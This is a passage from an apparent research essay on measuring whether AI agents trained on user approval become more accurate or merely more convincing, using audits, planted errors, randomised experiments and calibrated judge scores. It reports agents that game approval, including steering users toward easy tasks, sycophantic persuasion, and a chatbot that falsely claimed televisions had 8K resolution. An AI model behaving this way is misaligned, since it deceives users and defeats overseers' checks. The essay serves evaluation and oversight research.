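Adaptation can also raise approval without improving anything. *When Both Sides Adapt* points out that a model can score better by getting users to ask for things it is good at. Suppose users approve 95% of a coding agent's work on 60 easy tasks and 50% on 40 hard ones, or 77% overall. If they stop asking for half of the hard tasks, approval rises to 84%, although the agent hasn't changed. An early comparison can also miss a real improvement, because users may need time to discover what a better model can do.

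The best argument for training on user reactions is that it has improved measures that don't depend on users' opinions. The Qwen Team's coding model, for example, repaired more real bugs after learning from engineers' replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations. Its method shows the model the user's next message, works out how the model would have answered with that information, and trains it towards that answer. The model improved at following instructions and on standard alignment tests, without losing other abilities.

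This method takes information from the user's message instead of just trying to please the user, which may be why it works well. A user who writes "the order number is wrong" tells the agent what to fix, and the agent can often check it. But a false correction would presumably also pull the model towards a wrong answer. Good scores on general tests also don't rule out the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, since their most harmful models often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity tests as they had before training.

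### Telling the two outcomes apart

A developer needs a count of correct decisions from a source the agent didn't influence to tell whether the agent has become more accurate or just more convincing. The shop could run the old and new agents on the same requests, have someone investigate the results thoroughly, and then show clerks both agents' proposals for the requests that both got wrong. If the clerks approve more of the new agent's wrong proposals than the old agent's, as in Wen and colleagues' study, part of the rise in approval comes from $f$.

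Averages aren't enough if an agent treats some operators differently. The shop would have to compare results across clerks, types of request and types of mistake, using cases like those in the training data. Williams and colleagues found that in such cases AI judges could recognise when an agent openly encouraged harmful behaviour but often missed subtler steering.

To find out which problem it has, the shop could also give some clerks the agent's usual summary and others the full record, including failed commands and the carrier's data. If the second group rejects many more wrong proposals, the agent is benefiting from what clerks can't usually see. If both groups approve wrong proposals but people who have never worked with the agent object, the agent may have changed the clerks' standards. Those people would need to have learned the shop's rules from a source other than the agent, since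 clerks who learned the returns policy from its explanations would repeat its mistakes.

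## Experiments and audits that supply the missing information

The refund shop can obtain much of the information missing from its log, though doing so has drawbacks. It can try actions that the agent has stopped taking, investigate decisions nobody objected to, test how often clerks approve mistakes, and wait to see how cases turn out.

### Randomising among acceptable actions

An agent that asks about every missing parcel produces no data on refunds. The shop's software can collect this data by overriding the agent to issue refunds on a small random share of claims and recording the probability of an override. The randomization also rules out hidden confounding on those claims.

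Suppose the software proposes a refund for a random 5% of 10,000 such claims. Clerks would override about 19% of these 500 refunds, and the shop could estimate that rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. But a refund is wrong for 40% of these claims and clerks approve 60% of those, so the shop would pay about 120 wrong refunds.

A wrong refund only costs money, but an agent that deletes files or emails customers can do irreversible harm. Developers can limit the risk by randomising only among defensible actions, such as refunding or repairing a cracked kettle. The log will still lack data on all other actions, and someone has to decide which actions are defensible. If developers use the agent's own scores to decide, the agent will never try the actions it undervalues. Randomising the order of options or the assignment of clerks is much safer than randomising the decision itself.

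### A small experiment and a large log

Jin and Syrgkanis point out that experiments that override users' choices disrupt their work, so they are usually small. Their method combines a small experiment with a large log and *replay*, which means rerunning each candidate model on stored requests.

Suppose the shop has two models, and clerks send the hard claims to the second and the rest to the first. The clerks know which claims are hard because they have spoken to the customers, but neither model can tell. The first model proposes refunds for 80% of claims and repairs for 20%, and the second does the reverse. With the approval rates from the earlier example, the logged approval rate is 91% for the first model and 64% for the second.

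In the experiment, the software assigns models at random, and clerks approve 75% of refunds and 80% of repairs. Replay shows how often each model proposes each action. For model $a$ and request $x$, the value is

$$V(a \mid x) = \sum_m P(m \mid x, a)\; r(x,m)$$

where $m$ is the model's output and $r(x,m)$ is the average reaction to that output in the experiment. The first model's value is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 80%, or 76%, and the second's is 79%. The second model is slightly better, and looked much worse only because it got the hard claims.

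Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and replay together give the right values, however biased the log is. The proof does not use the log, which can only help afterwards by reducing the estimation error. An ordinary A/B test would also give the right averages, since the theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. Replay gets more information from the scarce reactions, because it also uses a reaction to one model's refund as evidence about the other model's refunds.

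The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Replay produces the same distribution of outputs as live use, and the experiment contains reactions to outputs of every kind that replay produces.
3. Given the request, the output and the user's hidden state, people react in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
4. Once the request and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state doesn't affect the output.
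5. The requests in the experiment are representative of those the developer cares about.

The fourth assumption holds when a model answers a single request, but it generally fails when an agent and a user work together over many turns. For example, a programmer may know that one of the project's tests is unreliable and tell a coding agent so after its third step. The programmer's knowledge then affects both the code the agent writes and how the programmer judges it. If the developer replays the original request with another model, that model never receives this information. Starting the replay from the programmer's message doesn't help much, because the programmer was responding to the first model's actions and the other model might have acted differently. The developer would have to simulate the programmer too. Jin and Syrgkanis leave such interactions to future work.

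For single requests, the experiment compares six ways of estimating $r$ on 48 news articles, with summaries by 20 systems and scores from an AI judge. *Regret* is how much worse the recommended system's summary is than the best one available. The last column shows how much each method's regret exceeded the best method's, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | Taken from the log | Taken from the experiment | Excess regret |
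|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | Nothing | The whole estimate | 8.8% |
| Log only | The whole estimate | Nothing | 7.9% |
| Learned features | A compact description of the outputs | An estimate based on that description | 77.6% |
| Corrected log | A first estimate | A correction to it | 7.9% |
| Pooled | Reactions | Reactions, and how much weight the log gets | 4.8% |
| Pooled correction | A first estimate and part of the correction | The rest of the correction, and the log's weight | 24.0% |

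The log helped most when the experiment was tiny. With 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental cases, regret was 0.0170 for the experiment alone and 0.0128 for the pooled method. With 200 experimental cases, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its regret with 20 experimental cases was 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000 log entries and 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000.

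Adding a doubly robust correction didn't reliably help either. For estimates of each system's average score, it reduced the log-only method's error from 0.048 to 0.039 but raised the experiment-only method's from 0.084 to 0.161, because the correction was noisy with so few experimental cases.

A second test used code repairs and varied how they were scored. When the score depended only on qualities such as a repair's size and focus, the learned-features method had the lowest regret, 0.004 below the better of the log-only and pooled methods. When the score also gave full weight to whether the repair worked, its regret was 0.042 higher than theirs. The features it had learned from the log contained little information about whether the code was correct.

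In both tests, Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the users and created the log and the experiment by resampling stored outputs. The log-only method came close to the best, so the simulated confounding can't have affected its results much. Real confounding could have a larger effect, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any choice of model with a live randomised test.

### Auditing a random sample

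Randomisation shows only how clerks react, so the shop also needs someone to investigate a sample of cases thoroughly. The sample must be random and include approved and timed-out proposals as well as overrides. If the shop investigated only the 120 objections in the earlier example, it would find that 67% of those proposals were wrong, even though the agent's overall error rate was 20%.

To measure an error rate $e$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, the shop needs about

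$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{d^2}$$

cases. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 860. The number hardly depends on whether the shop handles ten thousand requests a year or ten million, so audits are relatively cheap for large companies. If each investigation takes ten minutes, 860 of them take about 143 hours. That is affordable once a quarter but not for every new version of an agent that changes every few hours.

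The same audit measures the clerks' false-approval rate $f$ less precisely. With an error rate of 10%, 860 cases contain only about 86 wrong proposals. If clerks approved 60% of those, the shop would know $f$ only to within about 10 percentage points.

### Planted errors

The shop can measure $f$ more cheaply by planting wrong proposals itself. The software can cancel a planted refund after the clerk decides, so approving one need not cause harm, as in Anthropic's study of coding agents. The shop would have to keep these cases out of the ordinary training data, because a script that rewards approvals would otherwise teach the agent to make the planted mistakes.

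Measuring an $f$ of about 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 planted errors. Planting them close together would change $f$, because people catch more mistakes when mistakes are common. At one planted error per hundred proposals, the test would take about 37,000 proposals.

The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones. Suppose the refund agent is right 80% of the time and all its mistakes are about the rules. Suppose also that clerks, like Beck and colleagues' participants, miss 69% of rule errors but only 18% of typing errors. If the clerks approve 95% of correct proposals, they approve about 90% of all proposals. A shop that planted only typing errors would use 18% for $f$ and conclude that the agent was right 93% of the time.

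That conclusion comes from the correction for trust bias, $(A-f)/(s-f)$, where $A$ is the approval rate. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

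### Why weak reviewers make the correction unstable

The formula is valid whenever $s$ is above $f$, but it may not be much use. Suppose a coding tool's users approve 86.4% of wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and 98% of correct ones, which is again a guess. If they approve 97% of all actions, the estimated share of correct actions is

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.864}{0.98 - 0.864} = \frac{0.106}{0.116} = 91\%$$

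If approval falls by one point to 96%, the estimate falls to 0.096 / 0.116, or 83%, and the estimated error rate nearly doubles, from 9% to 17%. The formula divides by the gap $s-f$, which is 0.116 here, so it multiplies every change in approval by 8.6. For the refund clerks, whose gap is 0.35, it multiplies changes by only 2.9.

Chance alone can produce such a change. With 1,000 recorded reactions, an approval rate of 97% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which becomes 4.7 points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance grows with $1/(s-f)^2$. If the gap $s-f$ is halved, a developer therefore needs about four times as many cases for the same precision.

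Errors in $s$ and $f$ matter too. With a good agent, errors in $s$ matter more, because most actions are correct and $s$ is how often users approve correct actions. If the true $s$ were 97% instead of 98%, the estimate would be 100% instead of 91%, and if it were 99%, the estimate would be 84%. Changing $f$ by two points in either direction keeps the estimate between 90% and 93%. Planted errors don't measure $s$, so the developer would also have to show users about 750 actions already known to be right to measure $s$ to within one point.

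*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. It also shows how to divide the test cases between known-right and known-wrong ones to narrow that interval. The interval protects a developer from overconfidence only if the error rates measured in the test also apply to the agent being evaluated.

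Comparisons between agents are especially risky. Suppose two agents are both right 80% of the time, but the new one words its requests in an unfamiliar way, so users approve 96% of its correct actions instead of 98%. If the correction uses the old agent's rates, it estimates the new agent's accuracy at 66%. If reviewers approved only 5% of wrong actions, the same mistake would give an estimate of 78%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against sharing one set of measured rates across models for this reason.

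### Calibrating cheap scores on a small trusted sample

Another approach is to learn directly how a cheap score relates to correctness. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) collects a cheap score for every answer and a trusted label for a few. It uses the labelled answers to fit a curve that predicts the label from the score, adjusting for answer length because AI judges often favour long answers. It then uses the curve to estimate labels for the remaining answers.

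The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five model configurations, one of which was set up to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano provided the cheap scores, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted ones. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ordered 99% of the pairs of configurations correctly, at one-fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all sample sizes and shares of trusted labels, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

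Uncalibrated scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, so calibration improved the ranking only a little. It improved the estimates of each configuration's quality much more, cutting the typical error from 0.083 to between 0.022 and 0.026 on a 0-to-1 scale. The usual 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value for uncalibrated scores, but did about 95% of the time for calibrated ones. Reweighting old answers with self-normalised importance weights ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend generating new answers with each model where possible.

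A curve learned from one model may not fit another if the judge scores its answers highly for different reasons. To check for this, Landesberg and Narayan collect 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new model and test whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. Three of the four new configurations passed. The unhelpful one failed, with true scores 0.31 lower on average than predicted. The method still ranked it last, but they recommend not reporting a score for a model that fails.

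The refund shop could use clerks' approvals as the cheap score and audits as the trusted labels. With the current agent, 86% of approved proposals and 33% of rejected ones are correct. The table applies these figures to the two agents from the previous section, one more accurate and one more convincing:

| | Current agent | More accurate agent | More convincing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 88% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
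| Estimate using the old $s$ and $f$ | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Estimate using calibrated approvals | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| Actually correct | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Average audit result minus calibrated estimate | 0 | +8 points | −13 points |

Calibration underrates the more accurate agent because an approval is stronger evidence when more proposals are correct. The correction with $s$ and $f$ handles this well because it doesn't assume a particular share of correct proposals. Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method. When they calibrated on a sample in which one outcome made up 30% of cases instead of 51%, their estimate was off by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by less than 0.01. When the proportions matched, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.004 against 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen, partly because it uses the whole score instead of a yes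 or no.

The convincing agent defeats both methods, and only the audit exposes it. With 50 audited cases, chance would hide the 13-point bias about half the time, but with 200 it would rarely do so. The shop can also add the average difference to the estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(S_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{audited}}\big(Y_j - h(S_j)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the proxy score, $h(S)$ is the share of correct cases expected at that score, and $Y$ is the audit's finding for each of the $m$ audited cases. For the convincing agent, the estimate is 83 − 13, or 70%. The estimate is right on average even if $h$ is wrong, as long as the audited cases are a random sample of the new agent's work.

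The formula also shows that the log contributes little when reviewers are weak. Measuring the current agent's 20% error rate to within 2 points takes about 1,540 audits without the log. An unlimited number of the clerks' approvals would reduce that to about 1,250. For reviewers like Anthropic's testers, approvals would save only about 4% of the audits.

The check covers only the average. An agent that gives worse answers to a few users and better ones to the rest could pass it, so the shop would have to repeat the check for each group it worries about. The trusted labels must also be correct. In the main test they came from another language model, so the results show that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's labels, which is easier than predicting whether a refund was correct.

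### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes nobody can judge an action well at the time, but the result is obvious later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that help people choose a product. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's features but the customer can't, so they rely on what it says. If customers rate the conversation before they find out what they bought, the chatbot can get higher ratings by raising their expectations.

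Liang and colleagues compared training on such immediate ratings with training on ratings given in hindsight, after a simulation had shown what happened next. In both cases, a language model played the customers and gave the ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

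Two hundred people then used the two chatbots, half with each. *True utility* is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
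| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would see almost no difference between the chatbots. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, because real people tested the chatbots, even though the training feedback was simulated.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can remove the incentive to mislead even if they are inaccurate, provided they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. An inaccurate simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice, but not to make bad products sound good. In their experiments, the simulation had access to each product's true features. A simulation for the refund shop would need data on whether each parcel had really gone missing, and a shop with that data wouldn't need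 the clerks' opinions.

The shop could instead wait for real outcomes, such as the carrier's findings, but these may take weeks and exist only for refunds that went through. The human study had a similar gap, because people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. A chatbot that talked customers out of a good purchase could therefore get a good rating in hindsight. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that one simulated outcome may not be enough for tasks with many stages, where it is hard to tell which step caused the result.

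### Auditors who make the same mistakes

Audits help only if the auditors notice what the operators missed. Anthropic's study offers some evidence on this, because testers and an automated check reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%), leaving 110 that neither blocked. The commands the check missed were therefore harder for people to catch too, and adding the testers as a second check would have helped less than their overall catch rate suggests.

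Suppose the refund shop's auditors recognise all 80 wrong proposals that the clerks objected to, but only half of the 120 that the clerks let through. The audit then finds only 140 of the 200 mistakes in 1,000 proposals. The shop would estimate the agent's accuracy at 86% instead of 80%, and the clerks' false-approval rate at 43% instead of 60%. A larger audit would narrow the margins of error without correcting either estimate.

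An AI auditor can have the same problem, especially if it uses the same model as the agent. When Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini grade its own code, its calibrated scores were on average 0.065 higher than the results of software tests.

The shop can reduce the overlap by giving auditors the carrier's records and hiding the agent's explanation and the clerk's decision from them. It can also plant errors in the auditors' queue to measure how many they miss, but only kinds of error that someone has already recognised. If everyone at the shop misreads the same clause of the returns policy, nobody will think to plant that error, and the auditors will miss it when the agent makes it.
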